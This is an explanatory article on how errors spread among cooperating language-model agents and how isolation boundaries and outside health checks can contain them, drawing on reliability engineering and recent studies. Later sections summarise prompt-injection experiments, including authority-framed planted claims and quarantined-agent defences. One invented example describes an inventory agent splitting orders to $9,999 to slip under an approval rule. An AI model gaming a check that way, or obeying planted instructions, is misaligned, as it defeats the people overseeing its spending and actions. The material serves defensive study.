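# Isolation boundaries and independent health checks in systems of cooperating language-model agents

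## Background on agents, faults and health checks

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. An agent is a language model run in a loop with tools, memory and a goal. Software around the model carries out the command in each output, such as a database search or a file edit, and feeds the result back for the next round. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), a guide from Australia's Gradient Institute, distinguishes agents from workflows, in which a programmer fixes the order of the model's steps in advance. An agent can handle more varied work than a workflow, but its behavior is harder to predict.

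A multi-agent system is two or more agents that exchange messages or share state while working on a task. The reasons for building one are similar to the reasons for dividing work among people. Each agent can have its own tools and specialty, some of the work can run in parallel, and one agent can check another. However, *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes the gains over single agents on popular benchmarks as often minimal. This is partly because each agent's output, including any mistakes, becomes another agent's input.

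### A release team of five agents

For example, a team of agents might maintain a company's billing software. A planner reads each change request and writes a plan. Two coders each write half of the change, a tester runs the result, and a release agent installs it on the production servers, the machines that customers use.

A system's topology is the pattern of which agents send output to which others. In a chain, each agent passes its work to the next. The release team is a chain that forks where the planner hands work to two coders at once. MetaGPT, one of the systems that Cemri and colleagues studied, is a chain of agents in software-company roles. In a star, every message goes through one hub, usually an orchestrator, which is the agent or program that assigns work to the others and gathers their results. AppWorld, another system in the same study, has a supervisor directing agents that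 each operate one service, such as email. In a mesh, every agent can write to every other. Five agents need four links in a chain or a star and ten in a mesh.

Reid and colleagues observe that an orchestrator's limitations become limitations of the whole system, since the agents under it generally cannot see the full task and so cannot notice that the orchestrator has divided it badly. A mesh has no single weak point of this kind, but a false claim in it can reach every agent in one step and come back to the agent that made it as apparent agreement.

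### One wrong version number

Suppose the team has to add reminders for overdue invoices. The billing software reads dates with a library, a package of ready-made code. The production servers run version 3 of this library, but an old note in the planner's memory lists version 2. Version 2 reads "03/04" as 3 April, while version 3 reads it as 4 March.

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines three standard terms in reliability engineering that people often use interchangeably. A failure is the wrong result that others see, an error is the wrong internal state that can lead to it, and a fault is the cause of the error. Here, the old note is the fault. It lies dormant, possibly for months, until the planner retrieves it. The plan that the planner then drafts around version 2 contains the error. The planner fails when it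 sends out the plan, because the coders then receive something wrong.

For the coders, the planner's failure is an external fault. Avižienis and colleagues explain that when component A fails, the failure appears to component B as an external fault and carries the error into B. In this example, the error passes from agent to agent in the same way. One coder writes the date handling for version 2, and the other builds the reminder schedule to match. The tester sets up a test machine from the plan, installs version 2, and every test passes. The release agent finds a passing result and installs the change. The team as a whole fails only when some customers get reminders for bills that are not yet due. Nothing crashes, and every agent after the planner does reasonable work on what it received.

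This is an error cascade, in which one agent's error spreads through later agents that take it as a premise. Reid and colleagues regard uncritical acceptance as typical of language-model agents, whereas a human colleague might have questioned an odd figure. Experiments have measured how often this acceptance happens. Avižienis and colleagues offer a useful way to see the weakness in advance. They define trust as accepted dependence and measure A's trust in B by how little A does to guard against B's failures. By that measure, the tester trusts the planner completely on the version number, though probably nobody decided that it should.

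The fault domain is everything that one fault can reach, which here is all five agents and the customers. An isolation boundary is an enforced limit on the messages, memory, permissions or resources that can pass from one agent to another. Suppose the company's engineers block the tester's access to the plan's technical notes and have a script build the test machine from the list of packages installed in production. The test machine then runs version 3, a test with an ambiguous date fails, and the fault domain ends at the tester. The limit has to be enforced because merely instructing the tester to disregard the planner's notes would leave them in its input, where they could still affect its work.

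Many errors never become failures. If every invoice had the month written in letters, the wrong version number would do no harm. Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, examined debates in which several open-weight models answered the same question and revised their answers over several rounds. Of 500 debates that ended correctly, 91.2% contained at least one error. Reasoning errors appeared in 35% of successful debates and 35% of failed ones. But 94% of failed debates showed a failure to recover from a mistake, compared with 37% of successful ones, and a wrong framing of the question persisted in 60% of failed debates and 8% of successful ones. Debating a shared question differs from passing work from one agent to the next, so the percentages may not apply to a release team. They do suggest that a designer has more to gain from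 catching errors between agents than from trying to build an agent that makes none.

### Health checks and shared causes

A health check is a repeated test, made from outside an agent, of whether it is running, progressing and producing acceptable work. A monitoring program can easily check the first two by sending the tester a signal and waiting for a reply, and by counting the tests it has finished in the last ten minutes. On the day of the faulty release, both checks would have come back normal. Only a check of whether the work was acceptable could have caught the problem, and that requires an evaluator, which is a program, a person or another model that scores or approves an agent's work.

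Avižienis and colleagues note that a mechanism for detecting failures can itself fail in two ways, by raising a false alarm or by not signaling a real failure. The release team's tester, which evaluates the coders' work, failed in the second way. Another tester that also builds its machine from the plan will install version 2 and pass the same code. This is a common-mode failure, in which several supposedly separate parts fail from one shared cause. The shared cause can also lie in the language model, since two testers running on the same model may both have learned version 2's behavior from the same old web pages. Even different models make some of the same mistakes. The production package list helps because it is an external anchor, meaning evidence of correctness that comes from outside the models being checked.

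### What carries over from engineering

Most of these ideas are older than language models. Shipbuilders divide a hull into watertight compartments so that a breach floods only one and the ship stays afloat. Data-center operators treat machines that share a power supply or a network switch as one fault domain, and spread copies of a service across several domains. A watchdog is a timer that restarts a computer when the computer stops resetting the timer.

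The watchdog carries over least well to language-model agents. It relies on a broken machine to stop responding, which is the usual design goal for servers. Avižienis and colleagues call a system fail-stop if its failures, to an acceptable extent, consist only of halting. Servers do not always meet this goal, and cloud engineers use the term "gray failure" for a component that degrades while its monitors still show it as healthy. For language-model agents, though, continuing after a failure is close to normal, because the model keeps producing fluent text whatever its input contains.

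*MAESTRO* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) ran 12 multi-agent systems at least 20 times each and found that 75% of failures were silent, meaning that the output looked plausible but was unusable and came with no error signal. The exact share deserves little weight, because the models were small, such as GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and GPT-4o-mini judged correctness where the experiments needed it. The share also depends on the kind of fault. In *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026), which studies faults in the messages between agents, 20.7% of 8,335 failures were silent. One possible reason for the difference is that the receiving agent can notice the gap left by a lost or cut-off message, while a wrong date format leaves no gap.

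*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) documents 22 incidents over eight weeks in a live personal-assistant system with about 40 scheduled jobs and 4,286 automated tests. In one, a logging bug saved a web server's error page where news items should have been. A downstream language model turned the error text into an analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" that had never happened (Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models), and the system sent it to the user as a routine digest. Wu calls this "fail-plausible". People reading the output caught roughly 70% of the silent failures, while tests and health checks mostly kept passing. That figure does not describe failures in general, because Wu selected incidents that had a silent phase, and it comes from one system whose operator also classified the incidents. The silent phases lasted from 13 hours to 60 days, even though the system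 had far more monitoring than most.

Asking the agent for its own status would not have helped much. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a weaker source, reports that in every observed case the failing component described itself as operational. This is why the definition of a health check requires a test from outside.

### Where these systems fail

Cemri and colleagues produced the most widely used classification of failures. They developed it from 150 traces, each a full log of what the agents wrote and did on one task. Their annotators agreed at κ = 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give. The team then extended the labeling to 1,642 traces from seven frameworks and sorted the failures into 14 modes in three groups.

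| Group | Share of failures | Failure modes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| System design | 44.2% | Disobeying the task specification; disobeying the role specification; repeating steps; losing the conversation history; not recognizing when to stop |
| Inter-agent misalignment | 32.3% | Resetting the conversation; not asking for clarification; drifting off the task; withholding information; ignoring another agent's input; acting against one's own stated reasoning |
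| Task verification | 23.5% | Stopping too early; verifying incompletely or not at all; verifying incorrectly |

These numbers come from models that are now old (GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and CodeLlama-7B), the newest of which dates from early 2025. OpenAI's o1 model, not a person, labeled most of the traces. The list of failure modes is probably less outdated than the percentages, which are a poor guide to how failures are distributed in today's systems.

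The 23.5% also doesn't measure the share of failures that better checking could prevent. A misread specification that reaches the user has got past whatever checks the system had, even if it is labelled a system design failure. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) points out that taxonomies of this kind cover failures with an observable sign, such as a crash or an unfinished task, but miss those without one. The release team's trace ends with passing tests and a completed installation, so an annotator without access to the production servers could easily have labelled it a success.

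The mix of failures also changes when agents stop sharing a workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) compares the 14 modes with failures among agents that keep private state and act for different principals (the people or organizations they serve). Three of the 14 modes (lost history, conversation resets and repeated steps) require a shared process, so they do not arise when each agent holds its own context. Other failures have no counterpart among the 14 modes because they occur only when agents have private state or separate principals.

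### Safe agents and safe collections

Reid and colleagues argue that a system of safe agents can still be unsafe, even when one organization controls every agent. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) supports this claim with a point from accident research, that accidents can arise from interactions among controllers even when every component works as designed, so checking the components cannot replace checking the whole system. The release team fits this description fairly well, apart from the planner's old note. Both works explain how such failures can happen but do not measure how often they do.

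Reid and colleagues name six failure modes and illustrate them with invented cases:

- Cascading reliability failures. Models do well on some hard tasks and badly on some easy ones, so a strange slip can enter a system that otherwise looks competent. A forecasting agent misreads "10.5K units" on a chart as 105K, and the agents after it buy materials, overtime and trucks for ten times the real demand.
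- Inter-agent communication failures. A power-grid agent calls a substation "stable", meaning that it is no longer about to collapse. The agent that writes public notices takes this to mean repaired and invites residents to resume normal use, which causes a second blackout.
- Monoculture collapse. Five fraud-detection agents built on one base model all miss the same new scheme, and their agreement looks like confidence.
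- Conformity bias. Agents talk each other into a shared mistake. Unlike monoculture, this comes from the conversation, so it can affect agents built on quite different models.
- Deficient theory of mind, which means acting on wrong assumptions about what other agents know or will do. One agent orders stock for a boom at current prices while another, working from the same forecast, raises prices by 250%.
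- Mixed motive dynamics. An inventory agent wants full shelves and a cash-flow agent wants little money tied up in stock. When the second demands approval for orders above $10,000, the first splits its orders into pieces of $9,999.

Isolation affects these six differently. Cutting messages between agents should limit cascades and conformity, since both spread through them. It does not help with a monoculture, where the agents share a weakness before they exchange any messages. It could well make misunderstandings and badly timed actions more common, because those come from agents knowing too little about one another.

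## How one agent's error spreads to the others

The release team's wrong version number reached customers because every agent after the planner accepted it and none dropped it. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built a mathematical model of agents' tendencies to accept and to drop errors, similar to epidemiologists' models of infection. They also planted errors in six multi-agent frameworks to see how far the errors would spread.

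### A model of one false claim

The model tracks a single false claim, such as "production runs version 2 of the date library". An agent adopts the claim when it states the claim or relies on it in its output. A coder that writes date handling for version 2 has adopted the claim, even if no version number appears in the code. An agent that mentions the claim only to reject it has not adopted it.

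Work proceeds in rounds. For each agent i, sᵢ(t) is the probability that the agent has adopted the claim at round t. The average of these probabilities over the whole team is the coverage, or the share of agents that one would expect to hold the claim. Two numbers control how the probabilities change:

- The transmission probability β is the chance that one agent holding the claim causes a given reader of its output to adopt it in the next round.
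- The recovery rate δ is the chance that an agent holding the claim drops it in a given round. It lumps together forgetting, self-correction and outside checks.

The update equation is:

sᵢ(t+1) = (1 − δ) · sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t)) · [1 − ∏ⱼ (1 − β · sⱼ(t))]

The first term covers an agent that already held the claim and kept it. The second covers an agent that did not hold the claim and adopted it from at least one of the agents j it reads. Inside the brackets, β · sⱼ(t) is the chance that agent j holds the claim and passes it on, so 1 − β · sⱼ(t) is the chance that it does not. The product of these (∏) is the chance that none of those agents passes it on. For example, if both coders have built for version 2 and β is 0.5, the tester adopts the claim with probability 1 − 0.5 × 0.5, or 75%.

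The equation treats the two coders as independent influences, although both got the version number from the same plan. The repetition might sway a real model more or less than the equation predicts.

To find out whether a small error grows, Xie and colleagues look at the early rounds, when every sᵢ is close to zero. The equation then becomes almost linear. Each round multiplies the list of probabilities by (1 − δ)I + βA, where A is a table with a 1 wherever one agent reads another and a 0 elsewhere, and I is the identity matrix, which leaves the list as it was. If this continued for many rounds, the probabilities would eventually grow by a factor of (1 − δ) + βλ(A) per round, where λ(A) is the spectral radius of A. That factor is above 1 exactly when

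βλ(A) > δ

In words, the error grows if the network feeds it back to the agents faster than they drop it.

### Mesh, star and chain

In a mesh of five agents, each agent reads the other four, so total exposure grows by a factor of four each round and λ = 4. In a two-way star with four workers, the hub's claim reaches all four in one round, and they all send it back in the next. Exposure therefore grows by a factor of four every two rounds, or two per round, so λ = 2. In a one-way chain, nothing returns to an agent that has passed its work on, so λ = 0.

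Xie and colleagues ran five agents for five rounds, repeated this 20 times for each topology, and chose the values of β and δ that best matched the observed coverage.

| Topology | λ | β | δ | βλ | Does βλ exceed δ? | Coverage at the end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mesh | 4 | 0.37 | 0.025 | 1.48 | Yes | 98.2% |
| Two-way star | 2 | 0.67 | 0.000 | 1.34 | Yes | 100% |
| One-way chain | 0 | 0.92 | 0.005 | 0 | No | 92.0% |

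The mesh and the star both exceed the threshold by a wide margin. No recovery rate could have prevented early growth in either, because δ is a probability and cannot exceed 1. In this model, a five-agent mesh can contain the spread of errors only if β is below 0.25, and a five-agent star only if β is below 0.5.

The error reached 92% of the agents in the chain, even though the chain fails the condition. Loops can't explain the mismatch, because although the paper calls this topology "layered", its appendix defines a strictly one-way chain. The mismatch arises because the condition concerns only whether a claim survives in the long run. If the first agent starts with the claim, the update equation with the fitted values gives the last agent a 72% chance of holding it after four rounds (0.92⁴) and a 97% chance after five. The claim does eventually die out, because the first agent drops it with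 a probability of 0.5% per round and no other agent can pass it back. But the first agent takes about 200 rounds on average to drop it, and a pipeline delivers its work long before then.

The release team's links all point forward too, so its λ is also 0 and the condition is almost no use for analyzing it. For a pipeline, multiplying the transmission probabilities along the path from the error to the final output is more useful. Even with feedback, λ does not rank topologies reliably. Xie and colleagues also tested the chain with backward links, adding each possible one with a 30% chance. A single backward link creates a loop between two agents and raises λ to 1, but coverage in this test was 82.3%, lower than in the plain chain.

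The fitted values are weaker evidence than the close fit suggests. The planted "claim" in these runs was a random codeword with no meaning, and an agent counted as having adopted it if its output contained the codeword. An agent has no reason to doubt or correct a codeword, so a δ near zero is unsurprising. The fit also gives every agent the same starting probability, taken from the observed coverage after the first round, and then tunes two parameters to match four later averages. Two free parameters can match four points on a rising curve fairly easily, and the match is weak evidence of which agent passed the codeword to which.

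β also varies a lot with the topology, from 0.37 in the mesh to 0.92 in the chain. One possible reason is that an agent reading four messages gives each of them less weight than an agent reading one. Whatever the reason, a designer cannot measure β in one team and assume that it holds in another.

*Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) replaces the single β with a separate influence for each pair of agents, based on how often one adopts the other's claims. It also adds a term for the new errors that agents make in every round. The threshold is similar. Existing errors shrink if the spectral radius λ of the influence matrix is below 1 and grow if it is above 1. The paper also states that the total error after t rounds is at most λᵗ times the initial error. This bound holds if the two agents in every pair influence each other equally, but it is wrong for a chain, where λ is 0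 and the bound would mean that every error vanishes after one round.

### Adding links

Extra links tend to raise λ, but whether the growth condition favors sparse networks depends on how much an extra link weakens the others. *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (Niu, Shu and Zhao, 2026) proves results for two cases. If every link carries a fixed amount of exposure, the early growth of an error is proportional to λ. If each sender instead has a fixed amount of influence that its readers share, each new reader weakens the sender's effect on the rest. Early growth is then the same for every topology, assuming that all agents are equally susceptible.

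The model also distinguishes three ways a team can resist an error. An agent can check the matter before it hears the claim, reject the claim on receipt, or correct itself after repeating it. The first two make the agent less likely to adopt the claim when exposed to it, while later correction only shortens the time it spends spreading the claim.

Niu and colleagues tested the fixed-exposure case with six copies of xAI's grok-4.3 and gave one of them a false answer. When each agent had two neighbors, an average of 0.67 neighbors adopted the false answer right away. The average was 1.33 with four neighbors and 1.67 with five. In all three cases, one third of the exposed neighbors adopted it.

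The one-third figure came from the design of the experiment. The prompts gave each agent a reliability figure for its own source, between 74% and 90%, and labeled the neighbor's false report as 80% reliable. In all 420 decisions the model followed the source with the higher figure, or declared itself unsure at a tie, so the false report prevailed only over the two of six private sources rated below 80%. The result confirms that more links mean more exposure, but it does not measure how persuasive a real mistake would be.

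The group's simulations of 32 agents show that risk rises gradually around the threshold in a small network, so a team slightly below it is only somewhat safer than a team slightly above it. With a growth factor of 0.64, where the theory predicts that errors die out, the error still reached seven or more agents in 4.6% of runs. That share rose to 19.6% with a factor of 1.20 and to 58.4% with a factor of 2.4.

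### Planted errors in six frameworks

Xie and colleagues ran their main test on six open-source frameworks for building multi-agent systems. They arranged LangChain and MetaGPT as chains of four agents, LangGraph and CrewAI as stars of four, and AutoGen and CAMEL as three agents sharing one conversation, which amounts to a mesh. In each system, they added a plausible but outdated notice about a data-source migration to one agent's standing instructions. In the chains, this was the first agent.

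The notice reached every agent in five of the six frameworks. In the sixth, LangChain, it reached 89.2% of agents on average, with a standard deviation of 22.1 percentage points between runs. The notice spread one agent at a time in the chains. In the stars, coverage jumped as soon as the hub adopted the notice, and in the meshes, coverage was complete within about three steps.

All six teams included a reviewer or quality-assurance role, but this did not reliably stop the spread, probably for the same reason as with the release team's tester. LangChain's reviewer, for instance, received only earlier agents' output, so it had nothing to compare the notice with.

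The infection rate depended heavily on where the error started. When Xie and colleagues planted it in the hub of a star, the rate was 100% in both frameworks, compared with 9.7% in LangGraph and 15.9% in CrewAI when they planted it in a worker. They attribute the gap to the hub's central position, but the linear model explains only a small part of it. In that model, an error at the hub of a star with three workers has about 1.7 times (√3) as much early effect as an error at a worker, while the measured ratios were 10.3 in LangGraph and 6.3 in CrewAI.

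The model uses the same β for every link, so one explanation is that workers accept a manager's instructions much more readily than a manager accepts workers' claims. Another is that some errors never took hold, even in the worker where they were planted. LangGraph's supervisor activates one worker at a time, and if the 9.7% is a share of agents, it is below the 25% that the affected worker alone would account for. In either case, an error can do the most harm when it starts in a hub, but a hub can also partly block errors that start elsewhere.

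Xie and colleagues also varied the time of correction in a simulated software team. On average, a correction at step 2 came after 1.0 rounds of polluted context, one at step 4 after 2.9 rounds, and one at step 6 after 3.9. They describe this as growing resistance to correction, but the measure counts polluted material from before the correction, which is almost bound to increase with time. It does not show that late corrections fail more often. They may well, since more of the code and tests rest on the false claim by then, but showing this would require measuring what happens after the correction.

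### Predicting damage from each agent's response

A more direct approach is to measure how strongly each agent reacts to an error and then combine the reactions. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called REPA (Response-Aware Error Propagation among Agents). The method runs the same question twice, once normally and once with a planted error, keeping everything else the same. Another language model then compares the two runs and scores how much each agent's input and output changed, with separate scores from 0 to 1 for factual errors, invented content, unfaithfulness to sources and irrelevance.

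REPA uses these scores to estimate two sets of weights for each agent. One set describes how changes in other agents' outputs affect the agent's input, and the other describes how changes in its input affect its output. To predict the effect of a new error, REPA needs only the change where the error enters. It then applies the weights agent by agent, in the order the agents run.

With a single kind of error, this means multiplying the responses along each path and adding the products. Suppose that in the release team each of the two coders passes on 0.8 of a change in the plan, the tester takes up 0.4 of the change in each coder's work, and the release agent passes on 0.9 of the change in the tester's report. The predicted change in the final output is 2 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.9, or about 0.58 of the change in the plan.

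In general, the total effect depends on the sum I + W + W² + … + Wᴸ, where W is the matrix of responses from link to link and L is the number of links in the longest path. REPA treats every turn as a separate step, even when agents speak several times, so W contains no loops and its spectral radius is always 0. The sum can still be large, which is why REPA can handle the one-way pipelines that the growth condition cannot.

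Yu and colleagues tested REPA on six workflows, using three Qwen models. Its ranking of test conditions, from least to most affected by the error, had a correlation of 0.83 to 0.85 with the measured ranking, where 1 would be a perfect match. The best simpler method, which ignores the agents between the planted error and the final output, reached 0.36 to 0.58. REPA's advantage in predicting the size of the effect was much smaller, with average errors of 0.22 to 0.24 against 0.25 to 0.26.

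The same pattern appears in ErrPropBench-10, which the group built to cover more subjects. It has 1,500 questions in ten settings. Seven are topics such as DNA, the Roman Empire and blockchain, and three are existing question sets that require facts from several documents. Rank correlation averaged 0.81 and ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, while the average error in size ranged from 0.02 to 0.49. For DNA, REPA got both the order and the size nearly right. For photosynthesis, it ranked the conditions well (0.82), but its size estimates were off by 0.39 on average. So REPA looks useful for deciding which of two designs is more fragile, but less useful for estimating how much damage an error will do.

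In the prediction tests, the model that scored the changes also received information about the planted error, with an instruction to disregard it. If that information affected the scores anyway, some of the agreement between prediction and measurement could be artificial.

REPA can also help find the agent where a failure started, by subtracting the part of each agent's decline that the agents before it explain. When Yu and colleagues disabled one agent, this method identified it in 77% of cases, compared with 43% when they looked only at each agent's changes separately. However, the disabled agent returned an obvious placeholder, which is easier to locate than a plausible wrong answer.

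In the paper, when the planted error was in task text that several agents received, accuracy fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on average, depending on the model. When only one agent received the error, accuracy fell by about 2 to 4 points. In one of the shared cases, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-14B agents working as a mesh dropped from 38% to 8%.

Xie and colleagues found 100% spread, while Yu and colleagues found that a local error had a small effect, but the two studies measured different outcomes under different conditions. Xie and colleagues counted agents that repeated or relied on a notice, which the other agents had little means of checking. Yu and colleagues counted wrong final answers to questions where the other agents still had a clean copy of the task. An error can spread widely through a conversation without changing the answer, and it has less influence when the other agents have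 good information of their own.

### When errors shrink along the way

*Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) studied errors that models make on their own. In 500 runs, chains of two or three agents answered questions on ten topics, and each agent saw the question and all earlier answers. The researchers split every answer into single claims and used a list of reference facts and a judge model to score each claim from 0 (well supported) to 1 (unsupported).

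In the chains of three, the average score fell from 0.422 for the first agent to 0.272 for the last. In the chains of two, it fell from 0.413 to 0.345. Jamshidi and colleagues also traced individual claims from one agent to the next:

| What the next agent did with the claim | Share |
| --- | --- |
| Corrected it | 35.2% |
| Left the error in place | 21.3% |
| Weakened it | 19.4% |
| Deleted it | 11.4% |
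| Made it worse | 7.3% |
| Spoiled or removed a correct claim | 3.8% |
| Changed it in another way | 1.6% |

Here agents repaired or softened errors far more often than they made them worse, but factual accuracy fell slightly over the same three agents, from 0.789 to 0.769. The scoring could be one reason. A claim that resembles none of the reference facts gets the worst possible score, so an agent can improve its score by deleting a true statement that those facts don't cover.

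The drop in the score also mixes two causes, the model's position in the chain and the model itself. The averages for each model match the averages for each position, which implies that GPT-5.3 always wrote first in the main runs and that LLaMA-3-70B always wrote last in the chains of three. A separate test with six different orders helps to distinguish the causes. GPT-5.3 scored 0.418 when it wrote first, and chains that ended with it scored 0.326 and 0.338. Chains that ended with LLaMA-3-70B scored 0.263 and 0.271. So a little more than half of the improvement seems to come from having earlier answers to revise, and the rest from LLaMA-3-70B making fewer unsupported claims by this measure. These figures are rough, and the same retrieval baseline scores 0.333 in one of the paper's tables and 0.352 in another.

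Jamshidi and colleagues describe the trend with a simple equation, in which each agent keeps a fraction α of the previous agent's error and adds some of its own. If α is below 1, the error settles at the amount added per step divided by 1 − α. For example, if every agent halves the inherited error and adds 0.1, the error settles at 0.2 however long the chain gets. The researchers leave estimating these coefficients from data to future work, but the equation helps explain why adding agents does not bring errors to zero, even in a team that corrects well.

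These errors probably shrank, while those in the planted tests spread, because the receiving agents knew enough to correct them. A model can correct a wrong statement about photosynthesis because it learned the right one in training, but training doesn't teach it which library version a particular company runs. In the experiment by Niu and colleagues, agents likewise rejected the false report only when their own source had a better rating. A chain of agents is therefore more likely to correct errors about general knowledge than errors about local facts (a version number, a file location or a customer's request), which are more likely to persist until something outside the chain contradicts them.

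### How well planted errors represent natural ones

Researchers plant errors so that they know exactly where the error started and can repeat the run, but the result depends on how they phrase the error and where they put it. Xie and colleagues demonstrate this in their experiments to test a message-screening layer. When they inserted a bare false claim into an ordinary message, it reached the final product less than 12% of the time in nearly every combination of framework and task, with one exception at 46.7%. When they presented the same kind of claim as company policy or as verified by an administrator, it reached the final product 85% to 100% of the time in five frameworks and 32% to 52% of the time in CrewAI.

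The 100% coverage in the main test came from a notice in an agent's standing instructions, which models are trained to follow, so the result best applies to errors that arrive with authority. The planner's note in the release team has that authority because the coders receive it as part of their assignment. An offhand mistake in a worker's message would probably spread less because it lacks that authority.

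The later fits to these attack runs also show that the growth condition predicts little about the final outcome. For CrewAI, the fitted β was 0.22 and δ was 0.02. With a manager and three workers, λ is about 1.7, so βλ is roughly 19 times δ and the condition predicts strong early growth, but the claim ended up in the final product in 42% of runs. Xie and colleagues call the indicator a heuristic, not a calibrated predictor of risk.

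*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) plants a wrong but correctly formatted value in a tool call and compares the result with a run of the same task without the planted value. This comparison, which Yu and colleagues also use, separates the damage done by the planted error from mistakes the agents would have made anyway. It cannot show whether, or how often, agents make such errors in practice.

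Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, looked for natural errors in the full logs of 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems. Most were wrong decisions or invented facts. The median error entered 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap between the error and the visible failure was 67% of the run. Planting errors near the start therefore seems realistic.

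In 72% of these runs, the log contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. Something flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but no response removed the error. Having good information is therefore not always enough to protect a team.

These numbers also have limits. Claude, Anthropic's language model, did the annotation and rated its own confidence as high for only 38 of the runs. More importantly, Wang and colleagues included only failed runs, which leaves out errors that some agent caught in time. Such errors are common, as Pitre and colleagues' study of successful debates showed. Realistic values of β and δ would have to come from natural errors in both successful and failed runs. The closest data so far is Jamshidi and colleagues' claim-by-claim count, which covers short chains answering encyclopedia-style questions.

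## What can be separated between agents, and what each separation stops

The planner's wrong version number spread because nothing limited what the plan could contain or which agents would act on it. Engineers can limit five things: the text agents read, the memory and files they share, the tools they may use, the machines they run on, and the time, tokens and money they spend. Most of the evidence on these limits comes from security research on prompt injection, in which outside text such as a web page or email contains instructions that a model follows as if its user had given them. A limit that holds against a hijacked agent also holds against a mistaken one, but security tests rarely measure whether a false claim made by mistake gets through, so their results apply only partly to such errors.

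### Five boundaries

Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety*, surveyed attacks and defenses published up to June 2026 and sorted them by five boundaries:

- User and agent. A user's text should remain a request or data, without overriding the developers' instructions.
- Agent and tool. Tool descriptions and outputs should inform the agent's decisions without taking them over.
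- Agent and execution. Something should be able to check, delay or block an action before it takes effect.
- Agent and agent. Other agents should not treat one agent's message as trusted by default.
- System and environment. Web pages, documents and stored memories should remain observations and not become commands.

Many failures cross several boundaries. Jing and colleagues classify each failure by the boundary where isolation first broke and treat later crossings as propagation. To decide whether a boundary has broken, they give each interface a contract that specifies the trust, authority, capabilities and stored state a transfer may involve. A transfer violates isolation only if it exceeds the contract.

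In the release team, isolation arguably first broke between the system and its environment, when the planner treated an old note as a current fact. But specifying versions is part of the planner's job, so any reasonable contract would allow its message to the coders. If the contract also lets the planner rely on its own notes, nobody violated it, yet customers still got the wrong reminders. The survey acknowledges that its classification takes judgment, and it seems to fit attacks, where something exceeds its authority, better than honest mistakes, which often involve no such excess.

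The survey also argues that systems are safer when their structure, rather than prompts, enforces their boundaries. An agent has to distinguish instructions from data in its input, and if it does so unreliably, every later safeguard is weaker. The survey gathers designs built on this idea but does not measure how well they work.

### Messages and context

A model's context is all the text it receives for one step. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) explains that the model processes trusted instructions and untrusted data as a single stream of tokens. Developers can mark some of the text as data, but persistent attackers have repeatedly got past such markings. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) proposes giving each tool call its own context, with only the data it needs and explicit inputs and outputs, much as an operating system gives each program its own memory.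 None of the agents examined in that paper had a deliberate policy of this kind.

A system with several agents may still run them all in one context. In *When Prompts Control Robots*, Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi (2026) studied simulated household robots whose actions all came from a single model call, so text planted in one robot's observations could affect the others. Giving each robot its own call stopped the spread through the shared prompt but did not protect a robot whose own input contained the text. The experiment used GPT-4o-mini and five runs per condition, so it shows the direction of the effect but not its size.

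Agents with separate contexts still have to exchange messages. *Better Privilege Separation for Agents by Restricting Data Types* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) limits what those messages can contain. A quarantined agent reads the untrusted text but cannot act. It passes its findings to a privileged agent, which can act but never sees the text. Ordinary code checks that each finding is a whole number, a decimal, a true-or-false value or a choice from a fixed list, none of which can carry an attacker's instruction.

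| Task | Attacks that succeeded, before and after | Tasks completed, before and after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Online shopping | 31.7%, 0% | 21.8%, 22.4% |
| Scheduling meetings | 63.0%, 0% | 90.0%, 91.0% |
| Fixing software bugs | 94.3%, 0% | 49.7%, 14.6% |

The bug-fixing agent lost most of its usefulness because it received only a file number and line numbers, without the description of the bug. The defended runs also seem to have included the planted text, which may account for part of the drop.

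Typed fields restrict a message's form but don't ensure that it is true, and Jacob and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not stop misinformation. In the release team, a field for the library version would accept 2 as readily as 3. A fixed list of choices would exclude 2 if a script filled it from the packages installed in production, but the script could then supply the version number itself.

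### Memory and shared files

An error stored in memory has more chances to spread than one sent in a message. *ConsistencyGate* (2026) points out that an agent writes a fact once but may read it many times, so a fact recorded incorrectly becomes a false premise for every later retrieval.

A stored fact can cause errors even when it is correct. *No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that serve several users from one shared memory or conversation. In one example, a user asks for last year's patient count and explains that "last year" means the past 12 months. The agent stores this, and a later user who means the calendar year gets the wrong number. Across two hospital databases and a simulated Slack workspace, stored conventions like this one changed 57% to 71% of later results. These rates do not show how often the problem occurs in practice, because the researchers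 wrote 34 conventions that would cause errors if reused and paired them with related tasks. All the agents ran on GPT-4o.

Yang and colleagues then had a model rewrite each record before storage to remove anything specific to one user. Contamination fell from 57% to 6% in the Slack workspace, but only from 60% to 41% in one hospital database and from 71% to 33% in the other. The rewriting cleaned the text but left most of the stored program code unchanged, and later runs copied that code. This matters for software teams because their agents mainly share code. For example, deleting "version 2" from the release team's plan after the coders have finished would leave the date handling for version 2 in the code.

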